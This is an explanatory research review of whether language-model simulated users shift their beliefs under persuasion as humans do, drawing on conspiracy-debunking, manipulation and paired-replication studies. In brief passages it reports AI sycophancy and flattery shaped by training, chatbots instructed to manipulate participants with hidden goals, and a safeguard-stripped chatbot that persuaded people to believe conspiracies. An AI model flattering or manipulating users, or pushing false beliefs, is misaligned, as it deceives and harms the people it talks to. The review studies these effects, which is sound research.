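# Do language-model simulated users change their minds the way people do?

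## What simulated users are and what it means for them to be persuaded like people

A simulated user is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that someone has instructed or trained to act as a human user. It writes messages a person might write and, when asked, gives that person's opinions and ratings. Social scientists use simulated users in place of survey respondents and experimental subjects, and developers use them to test and train other AI systems. Many simulated users encounter arguments, sales pitches or flattery, and their usefulness then depends on whether they react as people would. Persuadability fidelity is how closely a simulated user's changes under influence resemble those of real people in the same situation. The persuader is the party trying to change the persuadee's view.

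### How a language model comes to play a user

Most researchers simulate a user by prompting, which means writing instructions that the model continues from. The prompt usually opens with a persona, a description of the person to play that gives their age, sex, job, and perhaps personality scores or opinions. It then includes whatever that person has just read or heard, which in a conversation is the whole exchange so far. It ends with a question, which may call for a rating or for a stance, a stated position on a claim, usually given as a number on a scale of agreement.

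Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, followed this procedure closely. They asked 391 people in the UK how much they agreed with claims about universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, showed them three Reddit comments on each topic, and asked again. For each participant, they wrote a prompt containing the person's demographics, scores on a short personality test, familiarity with the topic, starting stance and the same three comments. The model had to predict the participant's stance after they read the comments.

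Personas can be much richer than that. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each and put the transcripts, about 6,500 words on average, into the prompt. Other researchers train a model to simulate users instead of prompting one to role-play. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained a model on about 344,000 real conversations between people and ChatGPT to predict the person's next message instead of the chatbot's.

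A short persona description fits many people, which causes trouble for persuasion studies in particular. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* that two runs from the same few traits will fill in further traits differently. They add that this is not a fault in the model, since the experimenter has drawn two people from the many who fit the description. So if a researcher collects the "before" stance in one run and the "after" stance in another, part of the difference may come from comparing two different simulated people. Kang and colleagues recommend writing each new trait back into the prompt before asking anything else. Pohl and colleagues avoided the problem in their main experiment by supplying the participant's real starting stance.

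### Three uses that depend on persuadability

Social scientists use simulated users to produce data. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines such simulations as accurate and verifiable output that researchers can use as if it came from human research subjects. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026) distinguishes simulations in which many models interact, often in a mock social network, from those in which a model answers a survey or takes part in a laboratory experiment. Errors in how opinions change matter more in the first kind, because each agent's new stance shapes the messages that the others read in the next round.

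Developers also test AI systems on simulated users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes how simulated users both write the user's side of the conversation and judge the result. A test for manipulation needs both. The tester lets a system talk to the simulated user and measures how far the user's views or choices shift. If the simulated user is persuaded by anything, the test will flag harmless systems as manipulative, and if it is hardly ever persuaded, the test will miss manipulative ones.

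The third use is training a system on feedback from simulated users. Kang and colleagues note that the simulator's fidelity determines the quality of the reward signal. If simulated users approve of responses that flatter them, training rewards flattery, whether or not it works on people.

All three uses need a simulated user that changes as a person would, as well as resembling one at a single moment. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats user simulation as a special case of a transition model, a function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. For a user, the state includes preferences, intentions and progress on a task, and the action is what the other party has just said. A model could predict someone's answers to an opinion survey perfectly and still be wrong about how that person's state would change during a conversation.

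### What can change, and what only seems to

In their survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) define persuasion as a deliberate effort to move what a person thinks, feels or does towards a chosen end. They treat belief change, attitude change, behaviour and the perceived effectiveness of a message as separate outcomes. A similar division is useful for simulated users. A belief concerns what is true, such as whether a drug is safe. A preference concerns what someone wants or would choose. A rating is a judgement of the system or the conversation. For example, Zhou and colleagues asked their participants about efficiency, how human the assistant seemed and their willingness to use it again.

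A person may give a chatbot top marks without changing their beliefs, or change their mind and resent the experience. Ratings can also change when there is no persuader in the strict sense. A chatbot that flatters users because training rewarded flattery can raise its scores although nobody intended it to influence anyone.

People do not always mean what they say. Social psychologists distinguish compliance, where someone goes along in public but keeps their private view, from acceptance, where the private view changes too. A customer who says "you're right" just to get off the phone has complied. Studies with people try to measure the private view by asking a survey question outside the conversation.

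It is less clear what a language model's private view would be. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) prompt a plain simulated persuadee to reply to the persuader and then report its "CURRENT internal agreement" as a number from 0 to 1. This mirrors the distinction between compliance and acceptance, but the number is also generated text, and nothing in the procedure ensures that the model has a separate private opinion to report. Moore and colleagues also built a persuadee that keeps its beliefs separate from its replies. It stores its beliefs as explicit probabilities in a Bayesian network (a graph of linked claims), updates them after each message, and only then uses a language model to write a reply.

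### Why a good assistant may make an odd user

A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of mostly human writing. Post-training then turns it into a helpful assistant. Kang and colleagues argue that the first stage yields a good stand-in for people and the second spoils it. They write the distribution of a next utterance $u$ in a context $c$ as a mixture over speakers:

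$$p(u \mid c) = \int p(u \mid c, z)\, p(z \mid c)\, dz$$

Here $z$ is the speaker's hidden state, meaning who they are, what they feel and what they want. A pretrained model covers many values of $z$, and more context narrows them down. Post-training rewards a single consistent voice, so the personality part of $z$ hardly depends on context any more.

The worry for persuasion is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please whoever it is talking to. Anthis and colleagues suspect that it follows fairly directly from instruction training, and they compare it to social desirability bias, people's habit of giving answers that make them look good. Naous and colleagues ran a related test in which a simulated user asks a factual question, the assistant claims not to know and proposes another topic, and a judge model records whether the user sticks to the original question. The models they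 had trained to simulate users held to their intent better than assistants prompted to act as users. They concluded from this and other tests that "better assistants yield worse simulators".

Naous and colleagues tested how well models predict the user's side of held-out ChatGPT conversations, measured by perplexity, where lower is better. Their trained user model scored 4.3, an ordinary instruction-trained model of the same size scored 21.4, and the raw pretrained model scored 48.1. The pretrained model's poor score is hard to reconcile with the argument of Kang and colleagues, though differences in how the two teams laid out the dialogue for the models might explain it. Zhou and colleagues later ran the same trained user model through customer-service tasks that 451 people had also done. It scored 62.0 out of 100 for overall likeness to the human users, while the best general-purpose model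 scored 76.0.

These tests mostly measure how simulated users write and behave in a conversation. Pohl and colleagues studied belief change directly, comparing successive post-training checkpoints of one open model family, OLMo 3, and found no general trend towards better or worse simulation. It seems safest to treat the assistant problem as a plausible but unconfirmed cause of unrealistic persuadability.

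### Matching the group, the person and the path

Aggregate fidelity means matching the average or the whole distribution of a group's answers, while individual fidelity means matching each person's answers. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* with a set of simulated answers that reproduces the human results perfectly. Randomly reassigning those answers across people leaves every group statistic unchanged, including the effect of an experimental treatment, but removes all information about particular people. Conversely, simulated answers that are all ten points too high give the wrong average but still correctly rank people by how much they agree, and a small human sample is enough to correct the shift.

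Process fidelity means matching the path by which people's views change. Moore and colleagues track this path by asking for a 0–100 rating after every message from the persuader. Two persuadees may both go from 40 to 60, one in small steps and the other by jumping to 80 and falling back, and measuring only before and after would miss the difference. Anthis and colleagues use "alienness" for the underlying problem of right answers produced by mechanisms unlike human ones.

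How closely simulated users must match people depends on the use. Someone piloting a public-health leaflet may need to know only its average effect, but testing whether a chatbot manipulates its more susceptible users requires knowing which people change their minds.

No simulator can match people's answers perfectly, because people disagree with one another and with themselves. The best agreement a simulator could achieve is called the noise ceiling. Park and colleagues estimated it by asking their participants the same survey questions again two weeks later, and people repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time. In the current version of the study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, simulations built from interviews and surveys together matched 72.8% of answers, or 92% of the ceiling. Simulations built from demographics alone matched 60.4%, or 76% of the ceiling. That is only slightly better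 than giving everyone the sample's most common answer, which matched 59.3%, or 75% of the ceiling.

Retest agreement also slightly understates how accurate a simulator can be. Suppose someone gives the same yes-or-no answer nine times in ten. Two of their own answers will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a simulator that always gives their usual answer will be right 90% of the time. A similar effect may explain a result from Moore and colleagues, who compared final beliefs in one persuasion task. All three of their simulators were slightly closer to a given participant than another participant with similar starting beliefs was, with error scores of 0.143 to 0.145 against 0.151 for the human comparison. Moore and colleagues treat this result as a pilot.

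### The measures, and an invented example

The basic quantity is the belief update, the stance after an influence attempt minus the stance before it. Averaging updates goes wrong if some persuaders argue for a claim and others against it, since successes in opposite directions cancel. The signed persuasion delta fixes this:

$$\text{delta} = (b_{\text{post}} - b_{\text{pre}}) \times s$$

with $s = +1$ if the persuader argues for the claim and $s = -1$ if against. A persuadee who falls from 70 to 60 under an opposing persuader has a delta of +10, and a negative delta means the attempt backfired. Moore and colleagues assign the persuader to support the claim when the persuadee starts at 50 or below, and to oppose it otherwise. That design needs a control group, because ordinary wobble back towards the middle of the scale would otherwise pass for persuasion. Their controls rated one claim while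 chatting about something unrelated, such as whether dogs are better than cats.

Mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between each simulated answer and the answer of the person it stands for. It ignores the direction of each gap, so errors of opposite sign don't cancel out. In the study by Pohl and colleagues, GPT-5-Mini's average stance differed from the human average by only 0.01 on a five-point scale, yet its mean absolute error was 0.82, close to a full step.

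For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether someone changed their mind, researchers often use Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate that chance alone would give, considering how often each side says yes. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hundred people read an argument. Eighty do not move, and twenty move 25 points towards the persuader, so the average movement is 5 points. A hundred simulated users, one for each person, read the same argument and each moves 5 points, so the averages match exactly. But if a rating flips from thumbs-up to thumbs-down only after a move of at least 20 points, twenty people flip and no simulated user does. The table compares this simulator with three others.

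| What the 100 simulated users do | Average movement | Mean absolute error | Ratings that flip | Kappa on flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves 5 points | 5 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody moves | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Twenty at random move 25 points | 5 | about 8 | 20 | about 0 |
| The right twenty move 25 points | 5 | 0 | 20 | 1 |

Mean absolute error is lower for the simulator in which nobody changes their mind than for the one with the correct average. It also does not distinguish the first row from the third, although the third reproduces the human pattern of movement and only assigns it to the wrong people. Raw agreement on flips in the first row is 80%, but kappa is zero because always answering "no flip" is enough to reach 80%.

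The result also depends on the threshold. If ratings flipped after a 4-point move, all hundred simulated users would flip, but still only twenty people would. The same simulator looks immune to influence under one threshold and gullible under the other. Checking for over-updating, which means changing stance more often or by more than people do on the same input, therefore requires measuring both how often views move and how far.

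Real data can resemble the invented case. Pohl and colleagues found that their participants were far more likely than any of six models to keep exactly the same stance. Participants who did change tended to move further, while the models made many one-step changes. On average, the models' shifts were only slightly larger than the humans'.

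## How much people change their minds: the human evidence

Most of the human evidence comes from online experiments in which paid participants rate a claim, talk to a persuader and rate the claim again, while a control group does something else. The main results are averages, which tend to hide how much more some people change their minds than others.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

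In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed each answer into one statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only people who rated their theory 50 or higher and randomly assigned them to talk with the model for about eight minutes. The model either argued against the theory or chatted about something unrelated.

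Belief fell 16.8 points more in the treated group than in the control group in the first experiment, and 12.3 points more in the second. When the researchers contacted the first group again after ten days and after two months, they found no detectable return towards the old belief. About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up, but even if all of them had returned to where they started, a gap of 12.7 points would remain. Still, although a model had rebutted the treated participants' own evidence point by point, only 27.4% of them ended below the midpoint ("uncertain") in the first experiment, compared with 2.4% of controls.

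These figures have since been corrected. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan announced on behalf of the journal *Science* that the team had applied its screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data with 2,044 people in the main analyses, down from 2,190, and belief still fell by about 20% of its starting level. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the result in two independent experiments. The error matters more for simulation than for the main result, because anyone who scored a simulator person by person on the original files scored it partly on the stray rows.

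Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, then ran the procedure on 2,193 new participants. Belief fell by 10.9 points with a GPT-4 model as persuader and by 14.6 points with GPT-5.2, while belief among controls in the second experiment fell by 1.4. One tailored conversation typically seems to lower belief by 11 to 17 points. That range comes from particular persuaders and from people who already believed something doubtful, so a simulator should face the same persuader before we compare its results with people's.

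Individual changes varied much more than this range suggests. In the GPT-4 group, the standard deviation of ratings rose from 15.6 points before the conversation to 24.6 afterwards. It would have stayed the same if everyone had moved by the average of 10.9. The confidence interval around that average implies that individual changes had a standard deviation of about 21 points, nearly twice the average. Some of that variation is random noise in how people use a slider, but the rest is real, and a simulator that moved everyone equally would miss it, as in the invented example earlier.

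The effects in the *Science* paper correspond to 0.79 to 1.15 standard deviations, which is very large for a persuasion experiment. Effects are smaller in other settings. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* tested 789 Americans in the days after an assassination attempt on Donald Trump and found an effect of 0.38 standard deviations. Two months later, after a second attempt, the participants who had talked to the model were half as likely as controls to believe conspiracy theories about the new event. Chatbots can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that a chatbot with its safeguards removed could persuade people who were undecided about a theory to believe it.

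### Who resists, and how

Trust is the most consistent source of difference in how much people change their minds. Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments and found that the effect grew by 2.1 points for each step up a seven-point scale of trust in AI. It was still 10.7 points among people well below average on that scale. Trust in the source therefore helps but isn't essential, and *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that belief fell even when participants thought the AI was human.

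People who are more attached to a belief also tend to change their minds less, though this finding is less consistent. In the 2024 experiments, the effect fell to 5.8 points among people who called their theory extremely important to their worldview. In 2026, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, found that among 1,802 Republicans who believed the 2020 election was fraudulent, the most convinced moved the most. Some subgroup findings are probably noise. Women moved 8.3 points more than men in one of the 2026 experiments, but the gap did not appear in the other or in either of the 2024 ones, so a simulator probably should not reproduce it.

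The ratings show who held out but little about how. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) describe what they saw when they went back to the public transcripts of the 2024 experiments. Resistance was central among the participants most invested in their theory. Some objected to the chatbot more than to its arguments, treating it as naive enough to believe anything written down, or as a product that liberals had programmed. Others distrusted the official sources it cited. A few lost patience, including one who was "sick of talking to a pile of wires and electrical impulses".

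Wardle and colleagues add that averages may combine people whose belief did not change with people whose belief hardened. They also point out that the treatment in these studies varies between participants, because the chatbot adapts to each reply. A simulated believer who answers politely will therefore have a different conversation from the one an angry person would have had, so if their final ratings match, that is partly luck.

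### Opinions, investments and supplements

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) studied more everyday choices on a larger scale, running nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave a position from 0 to 100 on a public policy, on how to split an investment between two funds, or on which of two food supplements they preferred. They then talked to Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. The researchers gave the model hidden instructions to push participants one way, and told it either to use manipulative tactics or not to deceive. The control group turned over cards with arguments that also favoured one side.

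The main measure was whether people who began on the opposite side crossed the midpoint to the persuader's side. Afterwards, participants could give up part of a bonus for a campaign group or a supplement trial, or stake an extra bonus on their investment plan. The money was real, or participants believed it was. The table gives percentages calculated from Akbulut and colleagues' counts.

| | Slanted cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
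|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: crossed the midpoint | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: gave up money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: crossed the midpoint | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: staked money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: crossed the midpoint | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: gave up money | 10% | 10% | 11% |

People's beliefs changed much more than the amount of money they committed. The AI had a statistically significant advantage over the cards on money committed only in finance, where staking the bonus mostly reflected confidence in one's own final plan. Results also differed greatly by topic. The model did best on investments, perhaps because the two funds were invented and people had little prior attachment to them. In health, the version without manipulative tactics did no better than the cards.

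Many people did not flip to the other side even after a model had argued with them for five or more exchanges. The share who didn't flip ranged from about a third in finance to half or more in policy. Yet between 31% and 46% flipped after reading a handful of cards. Akbulut and colleagues mostly report odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome (those who showed it divided by those who didn't) in two groups. For policy flips, the odds ratio for the manipulative model against the cards is about 2.1. A simulator could reproduce that ratio with flip rates of 19% for the model and 10% for the cards, even though at least 31% of people flipped after reading the cards, so the raw percentages are the better target.

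The researchers also had another language model count manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in the policy conversations. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of responses from the model told to manipulate, against 8.8% from the model given only a goal. There was no significant difference between the two models in how many people changed sides on policy, though the manipulative model did change more minds on health. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, while disparaging an out-group and casting doubt on other sources of information were associated with more. These correlations are weak evidence of the tactics' effects. A model may turn to guilt because the other person isn't changing their mind, and the judge model was right only 57% of the time on a deliberately hard set of examples, which would make any real link harder to detect.

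Akbulut and colleagues repeated the policy conversations with simulated participants, each assigned high or low expertise and high or low resistance. The cue rates rose to 64.5% and 22.3%. The researchers think the persuader behaved differently because simulated participants behave differently from real ones in conversation. The comparison is imperfect because, with no people at risk, they could prompt the persuader more aggressively. If they are right, though, unrealistic simulated participants distort measurements of the persuader as well as of themselves.

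Results differed by country in every domain. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants usually resembled each other. In health and policy, Indian participants were more willing to sign, seek advice or commit money, but their views strengthened less often. Akbulut and colleagues pooled the AI and card groups for these comparisons, so the gaps may partly reflect how people in each country use a 0–100 scale or respond to a paid study. Whatever the cause, a simulator tuned on American data would mispredict Indian participants' responses.

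### Human persuaders and AI persuaders

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) compared human and AI persuaders in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. They gave 888 people a ten-question quiz with two options per question and paid them for correct answers. Some took the quiz alone, and others chatted with a partner, either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. For each question, the researchers secretly told the partner to argue for the right or the wrong answer, and human partners earned money for succeeding.

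Quiz takers chose the answer their partner argued for 67.5% of the time when the partner was Claude and 59.9% of the time when the partner was human. A quiz taker who ignored the partner would agree with a randomly chosen side 50% of the time, however much they knew. The effect is clearer in accuracy, which was 88.6% when Claude steered people to the correct answer and 54.3% when it steered them away. With human partners, the figures were 85.1% and 64.6%. Individual quiz takers' agreement ranged from 10% to 100% with Claude and from 0% to 100% with humans.

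Claude's influence also weakened over the ten questions, while the human persuaders' did not. Liu and colleagues attribute this to people noticing that the AI was unreliable. This is a useful test for simulators because a simulated user would have to remember being misled and trust the persuader less as a result.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found an average difference between AI and human persuaders of 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. Sampling error would explain only about a quarter of the variation between results. The studies ranged from vaccine messages to live political debates, and some measured opinions while others measured choices or only how effective people thought a message was. Type of language model, format and topic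 together accounted for most of the variation, but with only 12 results, a flexible statistical model could explain nearly that much by chance. All seven studies used language models that are now old. Because the meta-analysis compares AI persuaders with human ones, it doesn't show how far either moved people. It does suggest that a simulated user who reliably favours machine-written arguments over human ones, or the reverse, is probably reacting to style in a way that people on average don't.

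### Flaws in the human standard

Participants may guess what the researchers hope to see and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. After a chatbot has spent eight minutes correcting them, they can tell which way their second rating is expected to move. Comparing them with the control group does little to remove this effect, because a chat about cats and dogs gives no such hint. One condition in *Just the Facts* gives a rough idea of its size. When the researchers told the AI to argue against the conspiracy theory without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points, against 10.9 in the standard version. If the pressure to please was the same in both, it explains about a third of the effect at most. It may not have been the same, since it is easier to go along with someone who has given you a reason. Telling participants beforehand that the AI would try to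 change their minds made no clear difference, although the experiment could only have detected a gap of at least 6 or 7 points.

To the extent that demand effects inflate the human figures, they make a sycophantic simulator, which agrees for reasons that would not apply outside the experiment, look more realistic than it is. They would also make a simulator that tracked private belief look too stubborn.

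Paid panels distort the comparison in several ways. *Just the Facts* began its first experiment with 3,988 responses and analysed 1,290. Most of the excluded respondents had described no conspiracy theory, but others had failed attention checks or used a phone. The people who remain are more careful than the public. In 2024 Costello and colleagues also tried a panel known for inattentive respondents and found a drop of 11.0 points, close to the drop in their second experiment. In standard deviations the effect was 0.53 instead of 0.79, because careless answers are more scattered. Comparing simulators with people in standard deviations can therefore mislead, since a simulator whose answers vary too little could show the correct 11-point drop and an effect several times too large.

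Careless answers lower the noise ceiling, which makes a good simulator look worse than it is. Answers that participants paste in from a chatbot make a simulator look better than it is, because it is then being compared with another language model. Costello and colleagues disabled copying and pasting in their second 2024 experiment and later screened for answers that looked machine-written, but no screen catches every such answer.

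It is easier for a simulator to match people's stated opinions than their behaviour. A language model can write "55" as easily as a person can move a slider, but it has no bonus to give up. In the DeepMind policy experiments, flips in stated opinion rose by about 15 to 18 percentage points compared with the cards, while donations rose by 2 or 3. A simulator that matched the opinions could still badly overstate what people would do.

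Asking people the same question twice within minutes can make their opinions seem to change less or more than they did. Some people remember their first answer and stay near it to seem consistent. That would make human changes look too small, so a simulator that changed its answers realistically would seem to change them too much. Others may read the repeated question as an invitation to change. The two-month follow-up in the 2024 study suggests that neither effect dominates, since ratings stayed where the conversation had left them long after most people would have forgotten the exact numbers. But people may still have remembered which way they had moved.

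Finally, people's answers vary even when nobody is trying to persuade them, as the two-week retest by Park and colleagues showed. In persuasion studies, the measured change contains the error of two ratings. If a person's answers vary around their true view with a standard deviation of 10 points, the error in the measured change has a standard deviation of about 14 points. A simulator that knew everyone's true change exactly would still miss the measured change by about 11 points on average, which is roughly the size of the persuasion effect.

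## Replications that pair each participant with a model

The most direct test of a simulated user is to give a model exactly what one real person saw and compare their answers. This pairing lets researchers distinguish a simulator that gets the average right from one that gets individual people right. Two 2026 studies used this design to study belief change, and their results seem at first to conflict. In one, models changed their stances in smaller steps than people did. In the other, models followed the opinions of those around them more closely than people did.

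### Predicting a stance after three comments

The small steps come from the study by Pohl and colleagues described earlier, in which 391 British participants rated three claims on a five-point scale before and after reading Reddit comments. A random half saw a claim in its negative form, for example that penalty shootouts are a bad way to decide football matches. The comments came from r/changemyview, a forum where people ask others to argue them out of an opinion. For each topic, the researchers compiled three sets of comments, one leaning in favour, one leaning against and one more neutral. Each participant read one set and ranked its three comments by how convincing they found them. This produced 1,173 belief updates, and six models predicted each one.

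| Model | Average human stance minus model stance | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.02 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.12 | 0.90 |

The middle column shows bias, a model's tendency to end up above or below the human answers. To test for it, the researchers randomly flipped the signs of the paired differences many times and counted how often the resulting average was as large as the real one. After they corrected for testing six models, only Llama showed a significant bias. The right-hand column shows the typical individual error, which was between two-thirds of a scale step and nearly a whole step.

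Among additional models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, larger ones generally made smaller individual errors, but size had no consistent relation to bias. Even the best of these models had a mean absolute error of 0.69.

### How far a clean bias test goes

Two things can differ even when a test finds no significant difference, because the sample may be too small or the errors may cancel. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) describes a better procedure, the equivalence test. The researcher decides in advance how large an error is acceptable for the intended use, and declares a match only if the entire 90% confidence interval for the error is within that margin.

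The p-values that Pohl and colleagues report allow a rough estimate of the confidence intervals. For the five models without a significant bias, the intervals all lie within about an eighth of a point of zero. This supports the claim that these models have little average bias more strongly than the original test could. But Llama's bias was only 0.12 points, compared with 0.07 for GPT-5.2, so dividing the models into one failure and five passes makes these two look more different than they are.

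The average covers three topics, three sets of comments and two wordings, so errors in these subgroups can offset one another. On universal basic income, people's support fell by 0.43 points among those who saw the positive claim and by 0.36 among those who saw the negative one. Support fell by 0.54 and 0.05 points among participants simulated by Gemini 3 Flash, and by 0.50 and 0.13 among those simulated by Claude Opus 4.6. The wording had little effect on how far people moved but a large effect on the models, even though each model's average over both wordings was within about 0.1 points of the human average. These models passed the bias test, but someone using them to choose between two phrasings of a question would get the wrong answer.

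The final stances of all six models were also distributed significantly differently from people's, mostly because the models chose the neutral midpoint too often and the two extremes too rarely. The models changed their stance more often than people did, but usually by less. Pohl and colleagues suspect that models trained to follow instructions tend to act on any option a prompt mentions, though they did not test this. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reports a similar pattern in other experiments, where simulations produced significant results for up to 83% of effects that were not significant in human samples, depending on the model.

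The table lacks a baseline that predicts no change from each person's starting stance. The mean absolute error of this baseline would equal the average size of people's changes. Since many participants did not move at all, it might be hard to beat, like the simulator in which nobody moved in the earlier invented example. Without this baseline, it is hard to tell how much of the accuracy behind a mean absolute error of 0.64 comes from predicting people's reactions and how much from knowing where they started.

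### Which comments convinced

The models' rankings of the comments were almost uncorrelated with those of the people they were simulating. Pohl and colleagues compared them using Kendall's correlation, which is based on how often two rankings put pairs of comments in the same order. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The averages ranged from −0.04 for Llama to 0.02 for Claude Opus 4.6. With this many rankings, random guessing would usually average within about 0.04 of zero, so no model clearly did better than chance.

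Disagreement among the participants may explain part of this. Some ranked a comment first that others ranked last, and the average ranks of the 27 comments stayed close to the middle. If 60% of people find comment A more convincing than comment B, two people picked at random will agree about the pair 52% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.04. With that much disagreement, two people would match each other hardly any better than the models matched people.

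But a simulator can do better than a second person would, as with retest agreement. If it always chose the majority's favourite, it would be right 60% of the time and score 0.20. The models should have been able to detect even a fairly weak majority preference, but they did not. They ranked the same comments highly whichever persona they were playing, so they were not hedging. Either the models shared a standard for convincing comments that was unrelated to the human one, or the participants had almost no preference in common.

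Comparing each rater with the consensus of all the others, a standard way to estimate a ceiling, would help decide between these. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) does this for an unrelated rating task. About 130 people read each set of comments in the study by Pohl and colleagues, which is enough to do the same. If a typical participant agreed with the others' consensus at around 0.2, the models' rankings would be a clear failure, but if the figure were near zero, the rankings would be little evidence either way.

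It is also unclear how much the rankings matter for belief change, because the comment a model ranks first may not be the one that most changes its position. The rankings matter most to someone who wants to use simulated users to choose between arguments.

### What the persona adds, and what the starting stance adds

Pohl and colleagues reran three of the models with prompts that left out the participant's demographics, personality scores or both, but kept the starting stance and familiarity with the topic. Bias hardly changed. Llama's average difference stayed between 0.11 and 0.13 points, and GPT-5-Mini's never exceeded 0.06. Qwen3's bias became statistically significant when the demographics were removed (0.083 points) but not when the personality scores were also removed (0.073), which looks like noise around the significance threshold.

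The researchers conclude that the personas had no consistent effect on fidelity, but this comparison uses average bias, which is a poor way to detect a persona's contribution. If a persona helped a model tell stubborn people from persuadable ones, the individual errors would shrink, but the average could stay the same. Another part of the study supports the conclusion better. There, the researchers looked for characteristics that predicted how people's stances changed. The useful predictors were the starting stance, the topic and familiarity with the topic. Apart from one employment category, no demographic or personality trait predicted the changes.

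If a trait doesn't predict how people react, including it in a persona cannot make a simulator much more accurate and may make it less accurate. Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3 updated differently depending on the participant's agreeableness, and GPT-5.2 depending on ethnicity and education, but none of these traits predicted how the humans updated. These findings come from short personas and one brief exposure to comments, and other work on personas has found more mixed results.

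The starting stance mattered far more. In a further experiment, the researchers withheld it, and each model guessed the person's stance from the rest of the profile before updating it. All six models guessed strong opinions too rarely, and their final stances were then significantly biased. Pohl and colleagues conclude that simulations of belief change are unreliable unless they begin from real people's stances.

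That is good practical advice, and the experiment shows that models are bad at guessing opinions from a short profile. But it does not quite show that models react less realistically from an invented starting point. Many people finish where they started, so a model that starts in the wrong place will usually finish in the wrong place, even if it responds to the comments exactly as a person would. To test whether the models' reactions also get worse, one would have to compare how opinions changed among real and simulated people who began at the same point on the scale.

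The distinction matters for what Pohl and colleagues call simulation drift. Suppose a researcher fills a simulated forum with real people's opinions and lets the models argue for several rounds. In the first round, the models change their opinions too often and move too far towards the middle, so the second round starts from a mix of opinions the real group would not have held. Errors can accumulate over later rounds. To take invented numbers, if 30% of people change their stance in each round, about 17% will never have changed after five rounds, but if 50% of the simulated people change each time, only 3% will never have changed. Many researchers start from random opinions, so the mix is unrealistic from the beginning.

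Pohl and colleagues tested a single round, so drift over several rounds is still a prediction. It is consistent with the finding in *DEBATE* (2025) that simulated groups converge more strongly than the human groups they copy, but models that agree too readily would also produce this stronger convergence.

### Guessing what someone already believes

Other paired studies also find that models are poor at guessing a person's opinion, even from richer profiles. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* compares models with 1,571 respondents to three surveys about false claims, two from the United States and one from South Korea. Nobody tried to persuade the respondents, so the comparison covers only their starting stances. The profiles included respondents' politics, attitudes such as trust in science, media habits and details about the people they discussed such topics with. The models rated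 how much each respondent would believe claims such as "Vaccinated individuals emit Bluetooth signals", and how willing they would be to share them. Averaged over 13 model configurations, the belief ratings correlated with people's actual beliefs at 0.24 to 0.32.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used much more detailed prompts, each containing one person's answers to over 500 earlier questions. The researchers call each simulated person a digital twin. Across 164 new questions, people's answers had an average correlation of 0.20 with their twins' answers, compared with 0.15 for personas given only demographics. The correlation was much higher on some topics. It was 0.62 on whether the government should do everything it can for the poor, presumably because the prompt already described the person's politics.

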